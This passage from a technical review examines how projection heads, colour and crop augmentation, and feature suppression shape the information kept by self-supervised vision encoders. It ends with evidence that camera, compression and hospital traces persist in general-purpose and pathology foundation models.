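The comparison networks make it possible to measure how much information the encoder itself has lost, which a test of h against g(h) cannot do. With SimCLR, training on different poses removed very little of the encoder's information about rotation (0.54 against 0.50) but most of what a linear probe could read about hue (0.83 against 0.30). The comparison is not perfectly clean, since the second kind of network also received ordinary image augmentations. Still, the head does not fully protect the encoder from the effects of the invariance loss.

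Garrido and colleagues also built an encoder whose vector has two halves, each with its own head. The first half has to agree between views. The second has to agree only after another network, which receives the rotation as input, has corrected for it. R² for rotation was 0.23 in the first half and 0.73 in the second, both measured before the heads. So part of an encoder can become as invariant as the output of SimCLR's head, at least when training lets another part keep the rotation.

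### What the head has to do

Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, describes the head's task with derivatives. Suppose that turning an image through an angle ξ moves the encoder's vector h along a curve. If g(h) stays constant as the angle changes, the chain rule gives

J(h) · dh/dξ = 0

where J(h) is the head's Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. The Jacobian vanishes along the augmentation direction dh/dξ, so a small step that way changes h and leaves g(h) where it was. It need not vanish in other directions.

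For example, let the encoder compute the two-dimensional vector h = (r cos ξ, r sin ξ), where r depends only on the object and ξ is the object's angle, and let the head compute the vector's length, r. The head's Jacobian is (cos ξ, sin ξ), the augmentation direction is (−r sin ξ, r cos ξ), and their product is zero at every angle. The angle can be recovered exactly from the encoder's vector, but the head's output contains no information about it.

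But the equation also holds if dh/dξ is zero, meaning the encoder is already invariant, so the geometry alone does not determine where the information is lost. Chaudhry proves that the head's output responds to fewer augmentation directions than the encoder's vector does, but the proof assumes that the encoder is not yet invariant. Measurements are needed to find out how far this assumption holds for a trained network.

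Chaudhry trained a small ResNet with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then gave it images rotated to 12 angles. Relative to the distances between classes, the head made each image's orbit, the set of representations of its rotated versions, only about 1.22 times tighter. Orbits shrank by a factor of 4.76, but the distances between class centres also shrank, by a factor of 3.89. The mean squared distance from the orbit's centre fell by a factor of 21.85, but that figure uses squared distances and includes the overall shrinkage. A probe can rescale its inputs, so overall shrinkage doesn't prevent it from recovering information.

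When trained to predict the rotation angle, a linear probe scored 52.27% on the encoder's vector and 37.55% on the head's output, while a nonlinear probe scored 55.46% and 43.56%. The nonlinear probe's advantage grew from 3.19 points to 6.01, and Chaudhry infers that the head entangles some of the information, or rewrites it in a form that a linear probe cannot read, instead of erasing it. That may be right, but it would explain only a small part of the loss, since the nonlinear probe's score also fell by 11.90 points. On CIFAR-100, the nonlinear probe's advantage grew only from 2.52 points to 2.97. Each comparison uses a single trained network.

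The clearest sign that orbit spread is a poor measure of information came from a small vision transformer. Its head reduced the squared spread by a factor of 4,015, but the linear probe's accuracy fell only from 40.75% to 34.92%.

The theory also assumes exact invariance, which the measurements above contradict. It assumes smooth activation functions, but the one in SimCLR's head has a kink at zero. It covers continuous changes such as rotation or a shift of hue, but not discrete ones such as mirroring. The information result further assumes that random noise blurs the representation equally in every direction.

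### Why the encoder keeps what the head discards

The encoder does not become invariant along with the head, even though the two train together on one loss. In *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024) attribute this to how gradient descent distributes learning across the layers.

The analysis begins with a network of two linear layers, an encoder followed by a head. If the starting weights are balanced, gradient descent keeps the two layers matched, so both multiply a given feature by the same weight γ. The feature therefore has weight γ in the encoder's output and γ² in the head's output. If the features have equal strength and no noise is added, γ² = 1 − α, where α is the probability that the augmentation replaces the feature with a random value.

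A feature that the augmentation never changes has weight 1 in both the encoder's output and the head's output. A feature randomised 75% of the time has weight 0.5 in the encoder's output and 0.25 in the head's, and one randomised 96% of the time has weights of 0.2 and 0.04. The weights are therefore always more uneven in the head's output. But a feature randomised every time has weight 0 in both, so in a linear network the encoder loses it too.

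Nonlinear layers change this last case. Xue and colleagues analysed a network whose units output zero unless their input exceeds a threshold. They proved that, under certain conditions on the starting weights, a fully randomised feature disappears after the head but keeps a nonzero weight in the encoder. Once the head's unit for that feature falls below its threshold, no correction from the loss passes back through it. On this account, the information survives because the encoder's weight then stays roughly where it was.

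Even slight pressure should therefore be enough to remove the feature from the encoder. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight a little during training, provides that pressure. Xue and colleagues show that with weight decay, the encoder's weight on the feature also approaches zero if training continues indefinitely. They estimate that a typical setting would shrink this weight by only about one part in 10,000 over a normal run. But the estimate applies weight decay once per pass through the data, whereas training applies it at every update, so the true effect is probably larger. In their experiments, stronger weight decay reduced the encoder's advantage over the head's output and could reverse it.

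Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head Is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, take a different route and ask how much the encoder's vector E can reveal about the label Y of a later task. Writing Z for the head's output and R for the target of the contrastive loss, they prove a lower and an upper bound:

I(Y; E) ≥ I(E; R) − I(E; Z) + I(R; Y)

I(Y; E) ≤ I(Y; Z) + H(E) − I(E; Z)

They conclude that a good head should act as a bottleneck, keeping what the contrastive loss needs and filtering out the rest. Their lower bound supports this less than it seems to. In their model R depends on the image only through Z, so I(E; R) cannot exceed I(E; Z), and the right-hand side of the bound is never more than I(R; Y), which the data processing inequality already guarantees as a lower bound.

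The upper bound is more useful here. H(E) − I(E; Z) is the uncertainty about E that remains after seeing Z, so any information the encoder holds about Y beyond what the head's output contains is at most the amount the head discards. The bound doesn't set a minimum for this extra information. The derivation also holds when Y is a hue or a rotation angle.

Mutual information is hard to compute, so Ouyang and colleagues used a substitute based on similarities between vectors. Their estimates of both bounds rose and fell with accuracy on later tasks. This supports using the bottleneck to guide the design of heads, but it is not evidence about any particular augmentation.

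The projection head also does more than filter out information. Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026), in *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, estimated that two random crops of a photograph show different kinds of object about 15% of the time, such as a mug in one and food in the other. Invariance training pulls the vectors for such crops together. To find where in the network this effect appears, they cut single objects out of their backgrounds and tested whether objects that often share a scene had similar vectors.

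The similarity between objects' vectors came to track how often the objects occur together, mostly inside the head, the layers after the encoder. For DINO, a method in which a network learns to match a slowly changing copy of itself, the rank correlation between similarity and co-occurrence was 0.09 at the encoder's output and 0.33 at its highest point in the head. Over the same layers, information about what the object was became harder to use. When an object's vector was compared with one other example from each category, the closest example was from the object's own category 92.9% of the time at the encoder's output and 86.0% of the time at the end of the head.

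By the data processing inequality, the head cannot have added information about which objects go together. It made that information easier to read from distances between vectors while making categories harder to read. Similarly, some of the information that a head seems to remove may only be rearranged. Chaudhry's nonlinear probes raise this possibility for rotation.

### Training with a linear head, or with none

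Without a projection head, the loss applies directly to the encoder's output, so the encoder itself has to discard the information that the head would have discarded. Xue and colleagues tested this by pasting handwritten digits onto photographs and letting the augmentation drop the digit from one of the two views, so that the network was trained to ignore it. A linear classifier trained on the encoder's output recognised the digits with 77.0% accuracy if the network had trained without a head and 97.3% if it had trained with one.

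They then replaced the head with a fixed, untrained rule that leaves the first coordinate of the encoder's vector unchanged and divides each later coordinate by a progressively larger number. Digit accuracy was again 97.3%. Making some coordinates count for less in the loss was therefore enough to preserve the digit information, which fits the feature-weight explanation better than one that requires a head with complex geometry.

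Linear heads perform better than no head but worse than nonlinear heads. In SimCLR, a linear classifier of ImageNet photographs was about 3 points more accurate with a nonlinear head than with a linear one, and more than 10 points more accurate than with no head. The linear head's matrix had only a few large eigenvalues, so it passed on some directions of h and shrank the rest almost to zero.

The vector (r cos ξ, r sin ξ) suggests why a linear head protects less of the information in the encoder. Any linear output has the form r(a cos ξ + b sin ξ), which changes with the angle ξ unless a and b are both zero. A linear head cannot discard the angle and keep r, so the encoder has to remove the angle. Chaudhry adds that under weight decay, directions that don't affect a linear head's output should gradually shrink in the encoder too.

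Chaudhry's comparison of head depths agrees with this. The accuracies are those of linear probes on a downstream task.

| Head | Accuracy from encoder | Accuracy from head | Reduction in squared orbit spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 68.1% | 64.2% | 49.1 times |
| Two layers | 73.4% | 56.5% | 57.2 times |
| Three layers | 75.2% | 51.1% | 78.5 times |

The encoder and the head's output differed by 3.9 points with a linear head and by 24.1 points with a three-layer head. The deeper the head, the less one can learn about the encoder by testing the head's output, where the loss is applied.

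Whether invariance arises mainly in the head or already in the encoder also depends on the training objective. In a published DINO transformer, the variance caused by changing an image's hue was about 2,500 times smaller after the head than before it. In a published VICReg network, it fell only from 0.0222 to 0.0166, and the representations of recoloured views pointed in less similar directions after the head than in the encoder. Barlow Twins behaved much like VICReg. Both methods penalise correlated outputs, and Chaudhry argues that their heads spread the views out to satisfy that penalty while the encoder stays comparatively invariant. This is consistent with the renderings of Garrido and colleagues, where VICReg's encoder held less readable information about hue than SimCLR's did.

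### Networks that learn from labels

A classifier trained on augmented images with labels usually has no projection head to discard, but its last layers could play the same role. Xue and colleagues found a related pattern when they added a head to such networks. They trained the networks on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100 and tested linear classifiers on its 100 fine ones. With ordinary supervised training, accuracy on the fine categories fell from 33.7% before the head to 29.7% after it. With a supervised version of contrastive training, it fell from 36.0% to 25.7%. Accuracy on the broad categories hardly changed either way. In these experiments, the differences irrelevant to the training task are between members of a broad category, such as two kinds of fish, rather than between augmented versions of an image.

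There is less evidence about supervised augmentation itself. In *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues trained ordinary networks on randomly rotated handwritten digits and compared them with networks whose layers are built to be rotation-equivariant, meaning that rotating the input transforms the activations in a predictable way. Both kinds classified more than 98% of the test digits correctly, but the ordinary networks had not learned equivariant layers, and the researchers conclude that their invariance arises through some other mechanism. This result concerns how the layers respond to rotation and does not show at what depth a probe could no longer read the angle, so whether supervised augmentation follows SimCLR's pattern remains open.

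Kvinge and colleagues prove that a whole network can be exactly invariant even though its feature extractor, the part before the final classifier, is not. Anyone who keeps only the feature extractor therefore has to test it separately. The same reasoning applies with or without labels.

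## Which image features augmentation training weakens

A projection head protects the encoder from part of the invariance loss, but the encoder, which is kept after training, still loses information. It loses more as the augmentation gets stronger, and it can lose features that no augmentation targets.

### How much colour an encoder loses

In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained several small ResNets on about 100,000 photographs from the STL10 collection. The networks differed only in the strength of their colour jitter, an augmentation that randomly changes an image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The researchers used SimSiam, a method in which a network learns to predict one view's vector from the other's. At the default strength, the jitter shifts hue by at most a tenth of the colour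 wheel in either direction, close to the one-bin shift on the wheel of 12 hues. Coarse hue could survive such a shift, although the researchers also turned about one view in five grey.

To estimate how much colour information remained, they summarised each image's colours as a histogram of its red, green and blue values. A classifier then received the encoder's vector z for one image and had to pick that image's histogram C from among N candidates. If its average loss is L, then

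I(C; z) ≥ log N − L

Guessing at random gives a loss of log N, which makes the bound zero. Because the estimate is only a lower bound, if it falls, the representation may have lost colour information or the classifier may no longer be able to extract it.

As the jitter got stronger, the estimate fell, and linear classifiers using the encoder's vectors became less accurate at recognising 102 kinds of flower and 101 kinds of food, two tasks in which colour helps. In another test, Lee and colleagues shuffled the red, green and blue channels of each image and trained a linear probe to predict which of the six orders they had used. With the default jitter, the probe was right 24.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance.

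### Invariances that spread and invariances that fail to appear

In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (2021), Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales separated the effects of spatial and colour augmentations. They trained three ResNet-50 encoders on ImageNet with MoCo v2, a contrastive method similar to SimCLR. For the "spatial" encoder, they used only cropping and mirroring; for the "appearance" encoder, only colour jitter, greyscale and blur; and for the "default" encoder, all five. They then altered 1,000 other photographs and measured the cosine similarity between each encoder's vectors before and after each change. A similarity of 1 means perfect invariance.

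| Change to the photograph | Untrained | Spatial | Appearance | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 0.81 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Hue | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Mirroring | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Rotation | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

None of the encoders trained on rotated images, but the spatial encoder still became far less sensitive to rotation. It also became more sensitive to hue than an untrained network. This makes sense because two crops of one photograph usually share their colours, so hue helps the encoder match them.

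Much of the information could still be recovered. Ericsson and colleagues used nonlinear regression on each encoder's features to predict the factors used to render the scenes in Causal3DIdent. For the appearance encoder, R² was 0.22 for spotlight colour, 0.56 for object colour and 0.88 for background colour, compared with 0.91, 0.93 and 1.00 for the spatial encoder. Object position could still be predicted from the spatial encoder with an R² between 0.84 and 0.91, even though that encoder was trained on crops.

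Von Kügelgen and colleagues found an R² of only 0.01 for background hue after training with colour distortion. But their encoder had eight outputs and was trained on the same scenes used to measure hue. The encoders here have 2,048 outputs, were trained on ordinary photographs, and had a projection head, where some of the information loss could occur instead.

Some invariances useful for recognising objects hardly develop. In *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020) compared MoCo v2 with a network trained on ImageNet's labels. They set a threshold for each unit so that the unit fired on about as many images as one category contains. For each category, they then took the ten units that fired most consistently while one property of the object varied. A score of 100 means that these units fired on every version of the object.

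MoCo v2 scored higher than the supervised network on invariance to partial occlusion (84.2 against 80.9), but lower on invariance to viewpoint (85.2 against 89.5), lighting direction (90.3 against 94.6), and swapping one object for another of the same category (62.5 against 66.1). Cropping hides parts of an object, so training the network to match crops teaches it invariance to occlusion, but cropping doesn't change the viewpoint. The contrastive loss also pushes the representations of different photographs apart even when both show a chair, which works against invariance within a category.

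The two sets of measurements give conflicting results for viewpoint, although both used ALOI, a collection of photographs of 1,000 objects on a turntable. By cosine similarity, the default MoCo v2 encoder is more invariant to viewpoint than a supervised network (0.77 against 0.64), but Purushwalkam and Gupta found the reverse. The likely reason is that their score is higher for units that also tell objects apart, whereas cosine similarity covers the whole vector and would be perfect for a network that gave every object the same vector. Calling an encoder "invariant to viewpoint" therefore means little without naming the measure.

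Cropping can also weaken the distinction between objects that share a scene, as the co-occurrence results of Aubret and colleagues suggest. Purushwalkam and Gupta trained one MoCo v2 encoder on 118,000 photographs of whole scenes and another on 118,000 single objects cut from such photographs. On a test with one object per image, the encoder trained on scenes scored 71.9 and the encoder trained on single objects scored 75.3. On full photographs, where the surroundings give clues to the object, the encoder trained on scenes did better, scoring 64.4 to the other's 59.6.

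Another method paired video frames at least 40 frames apart and tracked regions from one frame to the next, so that the two views differed in ways that occur naturally. Compared with standard training on frames from the same videos, this raised the viewpoint score from 81.6 to 85.0 and the score for different objects of one category from 43.8 to 48.8.

### Later tasks that need opposite invariances

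Ericsson and colleagues froze the encoders and trained linear models on top of them for several tasks. The table gives accuracy for the recognition tasks and R² for locating facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes.

| Task | Untrained | Spatial | Appearance | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object categories (Caltech101) | 25% | 65% | 57% | 87% |
| Kinds of flower | 21% | 74% | 20% | 83% |
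| Facial landmarks (300W) | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.47 |

The appearance encoder was best at locating landmarks but no better than an untrained network at recognising flowers. The spatial encoder was worse than an untrained network at locating landmarks. No single set of augmentations was best for every task, as one would expect if each set removes information that some task needs.

However, adding colour augmentations to the spatial ones raised accuracy on flowers from 74% to 83%, even though flower classification is a standard example of a task that needs colour. *Planckian Jitter* had found that colour augmentation lowered accuracy on flowers. Colour augmentation must therefore do something useful besides removing colour, at least in some settings.

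### Feature suppression

Learning an easy feature can keep a network from learning others. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, call this feature suppression and built datasets to measure it. In one group of these datasets, each image contains two handwritten digits at random positions on a 112-by-112-pixel canvas. One digit is always 20 pixels wide, while the size of the other varies between datasets. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset with SimCLR, using only cropping and resizing as augmentations, then tested linear classifiers on images of a single digit.

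| Width of the larger digit, in pixels | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 20-pixel digits, SimCLR | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| Accuracy on larger digits, SimCLR | 98.7% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy on 20-pixel digits, training with labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |

An untrained network scored 16.5% on the small digits, so SimCLR had learned almost nothing about them by the last column. No augmentation specifically targeted the small digit, and the supervised network learned both digits easily. Lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 helped, but accuracy on the small digits still fell to 39.9%.

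In another dataset, each image had red, green and blue channels plus extra channels that held a random number in binary. The augmentations did not change the extra channels, so the number was the same in both views. With fewer than 15 of these bits, the encoder ignored the visible image altogether. The extra bits harmed a variational autoencoder, a network that learns by reconstructing its input, much less.

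By a rough calculation, picking out a view's partner from SimCLR's default of 8,191 candidates takes log₂ 8,191 ≈ 13 bits, which may explain why so few bits are enough. A feature that supplies 13 bits and is the same in both views can bring the loss close to its minimum on its own. Making the network learn each further bit requires doubling the batch size, and Chen, Luo and Li estimate that 30 bits would take a batch of more than a billion images.

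Better optimisation would not necessarily prevent this. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021), Robinson, Sun and colleagues proved that an encoder can reach the minimum of the contrastive loss whether it keeps a given feature or suppresses it. An encoder suppresses a feature, by their definition, if its outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes, which makes the feature absent in the sense of the first section. The proof assumes unlimited candidates, and independent features that are each spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output. If colour and shape are two such features, an encoder that outputs only colour gives both views the same vector and spreads its outputs evenly, so it reaches the minimum loss, as does an encoder that outputs only shape.

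This is consistent with the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, in which the ideal encoder keeps all of the content. Their encoder has one output for each content variable, and a smooth encoder can fill that output space only by using every content variable. In the suppression result, a single feature is enough to fill the output space.

Robinson and colleagues then trained 33 encoders without colour augmentation on artificial images with ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with a lower contrastive loss tended to be better for predicting colour but worse for shape and texture. A high temperature favoured colour, and a low one favoured shape and texture at colour's expense. To reduce the trade-off, they subtracted a constant from the similarity of the correct pair and added it to the similarity of every wrong pair before computing the loss, so that a feature that barely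 separated them was no longer enough. This improved accuracy for all three at once. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the gain was small, from 80.4% to 81.1%. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) instead trains in stages, each meant to pick up features that earlier ones missed.

Suppression could explain the flower results. Without colour augmentation, the encoder may be able to pair up the crops by colour alone, so it learns little about petals. Moderate jitter makes colour less reliable, which forces the encoder to learn other features. With stronger jitter, the loss of colour information outweighs the gain in other features. Ericsson and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

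### Whether invariance is the reason augmentation works

*Feature Dropout* goes further and argues that augmentation works partly because it blocks easy features, in addition to specifying invariances. Complete invariance to some common augmentations would be disastrous. Enough brightness shifts in a row turn any photograph black, so exact invariance to them would give all photographs the same representation. Exact invariance to cropping would likewise merge photographs linked by chains of shared crops.

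The researchers tested the idea with a viewmaker, a network that learns to add limited distortions to images to make the contrastive task as hard as possible. They pasted digits onto small photographs from CIFAR-10, and the viewmaker learned to make the digits illegible in some views but not others. An encoder invariant to whatever the views change should have lost the digits. Instead, linear classifiers recognised them with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 86.7% under SimCLR's standard augmentations. Accuracy on the photographed objects was also higher, at 69.3% compared with 58.8%. When letters replaced the digits, the viewmaker gave higher accuracy on the letters (96.9% against 94.1%) but lower accuracy on the objects (71.9% against 74.8%). On plain photographs, it did slightly worse than the standard augmentations.

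The paper also proves a theorem about a linear contrastive model. If the model has already partly learned one feature, adding noise to that feature makes the next step of gradient descent improve less well-learned features more than it otherwise would. This is plausible because the gradient that pulls two views together is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct partner. Once an easy feature has brought p close to 1, little gradient remains for learning other features. Adding noise to the easy feature lowers p, which increases the gradient again. The theorem covers a single training step under several conditions, and the experiments used four artificial datasets, so the evidence about ordinary photographs is indirect.

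In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) propose instead that augmentation helps mainly by making the training data more varied. They retrained DINOv2, which normally applies colour jitter, greyscale, blur and other changes to each crop independently. In their "shared" version, they applied the same colour changes to every crop of a photograph. The network still trained on recoloured images, but the loss no longer required it to match differently coloured views.

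On ImageNet, the shared version was 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the original after training on about a million images, but only 0.4 points less after training on 142 million. On the largest dataset, cropping without colour changes or random resizing reached 83.4%, compared with 84.4% for the original. Earlier experiments had suggested a far greater need for augmentation. SimCLR had lost 27.6 points with only cropping and resizing. DINOv2 lost 29.1 points when the researchers trained it on the small dataset with settings meant for the large ones, so part of the apparent need for augmentation came from poor tuning.

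The suppression account does not easily explain these results either. When both crops get the same colour change, their colours still match, so the model can still use colour as a shortcut, but accuracy hardly drops. DINOv2 may be less prone to suppression than SimCLR because it also learns to fill in masked patches of each image. But even without that part of the loss, training on crops alone reached 82.1%, compared with 84.0% with all augmentations.

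There are good reasons to doubt the stronger claim that invariance does not matter. Moutakanni and colleagues still trained every version on crops, so they removed the pressure towards invariance to colour but not to position. The average similarity between 16 augmented views of an image fell only from 0.69 to 0.64 in the shared version, and to 0.56 with plain cropping. The gap between training with and without the colour changes also widened with network size, from 0.6 points for the smaller networks to 1.5 for the largest. Plain cropping had mixed effects on other tasks, raising accuracy from 80.3% to 85.1% on traffic signs but lowering it from 80.1% to 76.9% on logos.

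Better accuracy on later tasks is poor evidence that an augmentation has removed colour information, because an augmentation can help without removing its target. DINOv2's standard training, for example, includes colour jitter and greyscale. But in the probing study by Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva, probes predicted an object's typical colour much less accurately from greyscale images than from colour ones, so hue still affected the encoder's activations.

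### Predicting the augmentation

A designer who wants the benefits of augmentation without the loss of information can add a second task that requires the encoder to keep it. Lee and colleagues record the settings ω₁ and ω₂ that produced the two views v₁ and v₂. For colour jitter, the settings are the four intensities for brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For cropping, they are the position and size of the crop. A small network φ receives the encoder's vectors for both views and predicts the difference between the settings. The total loss is

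L = L_invariance + λ ‖φ(f(v₁), f(v₂)) − (ω₁ − ω₂)‖²

where f is the encoder and λ sets the weight of the new task. If f were exactly invariant, φ would receive two identical vectors and could do no better than predict the average difference, which is zero. For an intensity that is uniform between 0 and 1, the mean squared error would then be 1/6. The encoder can lower this error only by keeping information about how the views differ. The invariance loss still applies after the projection head, so the head can discard that information.

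With the small ResNet on STL10, the changes were as follows.

| Test | SimSiam | With prediction of crop and colour |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of flower | 59.2% | 72.2% |
| Kinds of food | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| Objects in STL10 | 85.2% | 85.7% |
| Order of colour channels (chance 16.7%) | 24.7% | 60.5% |
| Which of four rotations (chance 25%) | 59.1% | 64.6% |

Most of the gain on flowers came from predicting the colour jitter, which gave 71.1% on its own, whereas predicting only the crop gave 62.1%. With a larger ResNet and ImageNet photographs, the gains were smaller (from 88.1% to 90.7% on flowers), and accuracy at recognising car models fell slightly. A classifier trained on labels also improved on flowers, from 76.1% to 78.2%, which suggests that augmentation during supervised training also removes some colour information from an encoder.

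The method needs augmentations that a few numbers can describe, so it does not extend easily to images altered by a generative network, for example. Another option is to give the network the transformation as an input, as Garrido and colleagues did with the half of their encoder that kept rotation. Joining the vectors of several encoders is simpler but takes more computation. When Ericsson and colleagues combined their spatial, appearance and default encoders, R² for facial landmarks was 0.65, compared with 0.52 for three default encoders combined, with little loss on object recognition.

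Lee and colleagues also checked whether their extra task weakened the invariance after the head. For SimSiam, the average similarity between an image and its augmented version was 0.926 without the task and 0.925 with it, so the two networks look almost equally invariant where the loss applies. However, a linear probe on the encoder recovers the order of the colour channels 25% of the time without the task and 60% with it.

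## Camera, scanner and hospital traces that augmentation misses

Colour jitter changes the attribute that Lee and colleagues tried to measure in their encoders. But the signal a designer wants to remove often reaches the image by several routes. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) describes how microscope slides come to carry traces of the hospital they came from. Some laboratories freeze tissue and others fix it in formalin. Stains vary in recipe and in how long technicians apply them, scanners vary in calibration and resolution, and compression adds artefacts. The patients also differ between hospitals. All of these differences carry information about the hospital, and colour augmentation changes only the stain.

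Recolouring a slide produces the same slide in other colours, but never the same tissue from another scanner. Even an encoder that is exactly invariant to recolouring can therefore keep information about the hospital. Suppose that two hospitals are equally common, and that a classifier can identify the right one 80% of the time from colour, sharpness or compression alone, with independent errors. Taking the majority of the three predictions raises accuracy to 89.6%. If augmentation makes colour useless, accuracy is still 80%, whether the classifier uses both remaining clues or only compression.

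Howard and colleagues trained networks to recognise which hospital a slide came from, using slides from more than 3,000 patients across six kinds of cancer. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a slide from a given hospital gets a higher score for that hospital than a slide from elsewhere, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. Stain normalisation, which adjusts every image towards a common colour standard, lowered the average AUC only modestly, and it stayed above 0.850 with every technique. Normalisation reduced some differences in average colour between hospitals but barely changed the differences in texture.

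Greyscale normalisation did not fully remove colour differences. When researchers added an artificial staining artefact to some slides from a single hospital, a network could identify those slides with an AUC of 1.00 before normalisation and 0.934 after it. Patient mix seems to matter less, since a network given only clinical characteristics identified the hospital with an average AUC of 0.623.

These networks were trained specifically to recognise hospitals, so the results show that the images contain information that identifies the hospital. An encoder trained for another purpose might still discard it.

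### Compression and camera traces in general-purpose encoders

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested what 47 ordinary encoders keep. These included networks trained on ImageNet's labels, self-supervised networks such as DINOv2, and vision-language networks such as CLIP. The researchers recompressed, sharpened or resized photographs, often too subtly for people to notice, and trained linear probes to predict the setting from each encoder's representations. On some vision-language encoders, the probes were over 80% accurate at distinguishing six JPEG settings, compared with 17% for guessing. They also exceeded 80% for three levels of sharpening and three of resizing. The probes were generally least accurate on self-supervised encoders.

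To study cameras, the researchers collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, along with the settings each camera recorded. People photograph different subjects with different cameras, so the researchers masked the central 95% of each image and kept the photographers in the training and test sets separate. They trained probes to identify the manufacturer from nine options, where chance is 11%. Accuracy exceeded 20% for every vision-language encoder and 30% for some, but no self-supervised encoder exceeded 30%. Probes were more accurate on unmasked photographs, probably because the subject is a clue to the camera.

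Self-supervised training usually includes strong augmentation, whereas CLIP's does not. To test whether this explains the difference, Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style network with and without colour jitter, greyscale conversion and blur. The augmentations greatly reduced the accuracy of probes for compression and other processing. Their effect on probes for camera settings was smaller and less consistent.

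None of these augmentations recompresses an image, so an augmentation can evidently weaken a carrier it does not target. Blur may weaken compression traces by destroying the fine detail that holds them. But augmentation cannot be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, another vision-language network, reveals less about JPEG compression than related networks do, even though it was trained without heavy augmentation.

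Ramos and colleagues also tested when these traces interfere with object recognition. They classified each image by the classes of its nearest neighbours in the representation. When they assigned compression settings to the comparison images at random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all images had the same setting. For sensitive encoders, accuracy changed much more when compression settings depended on class. For example, images of the wrong classes appeared more similar to the test image when they shared its compression setting and images of the right class did not.

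The same happened with real cameras. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used the encoders to match a query photograph to its counterpart from the other camera. All the encoders did worse when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query. An encoder that was nearly perfect when the wrong candidates came from the other type could fall below 85%.

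### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

In hospital data, such alignment between source and class is common. Pathology foundation models are large encoders trained on collections of tissue slides, mostly without labels, for use in many later tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten of them on 2,000 small tissue patches from five medical centres and five cancer types. Each centre supplied at least three of the cancer types. Always guessing the most common centre, or the most common cancer, would be right 25% of the time.

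Linear probes identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 69% to 83%. For another encoder, which was designed to be more robust but trained on a small single-tissue dataset, accuracy was only 69% for the centre and 49% for the cancer type.

De Jong and colleagues also looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch. Their robustness index is

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

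Only one encoder, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had an index of 0.74. When a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted the wrong cancer type for a patch, 20% of the neighbours responsible would have come from the patch's own centre if the centre made no difference. In Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest such neighbours came from the same centre.

An encoder with a high index can still retain information about the centre. Virchow2 arranges its vectors more by cancer type, but a linear probe on its main output vector identified the centre with 95.7% accuracy, about the same as for UNI, an encoder whose index was only 0.88.

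A trained classifier may not ignore the directions that encode the centre. De Jong and colleagues found that logistic regression was more likely to misclassify patches that nearest-neighbour classifiers got wrong because of the centre, though some of these patches may just be difficult for every classifier.

*Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) provides a more direct test. The researchers trained linear classifiers to tell tumour from healthy tissue using patches from two Dutch hospitals. When both classes were equally common at each hospital, accuracy was above 90%. They then took all the training tumours from one hospital and all the healthy tissue from the other, and reversed the arrangement for the test. Accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing, so the classifiers had relied on differences between the hospitals. Stain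 normalisation raised accuracy, but it remained below chance.

Linear probes could still identify the hospital after normalisation, with over 97% accuracy for most encoders in this collection and over 80% in another collection with five sources. Classifiers based on distances between vectors lost more accuracy than linear probes did, so Kömen and colleagues inferred that normalisation removes the dominant part of the hospital signature and leaves subtler parts.

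The strength of an encoder's hospital signature did not predict how much it harmed tumour classifiers. The hospital was generally easier to identify from the features of newer encoders such as UNI than from those of older ones, but classifiers built on the newer encoders were slightly more robust when hospital and diagnosis were partly correlated.

Howard and colleagues had found similar shortcuts without constructing the correlation themselves. Networks predicted the ancestry of breast cancer patients from slides with an AUC of 0.798 when the training and test slides came from the same hospitals, but only 0.507 when they came from different ones. Keeping the hospitals separate also meant that 20 of the 56 characteristics that had seemed predictable could no longer be predicted significantly. Tumour features with a clear basis in the tissue, such as grade, were mostly unaffected.

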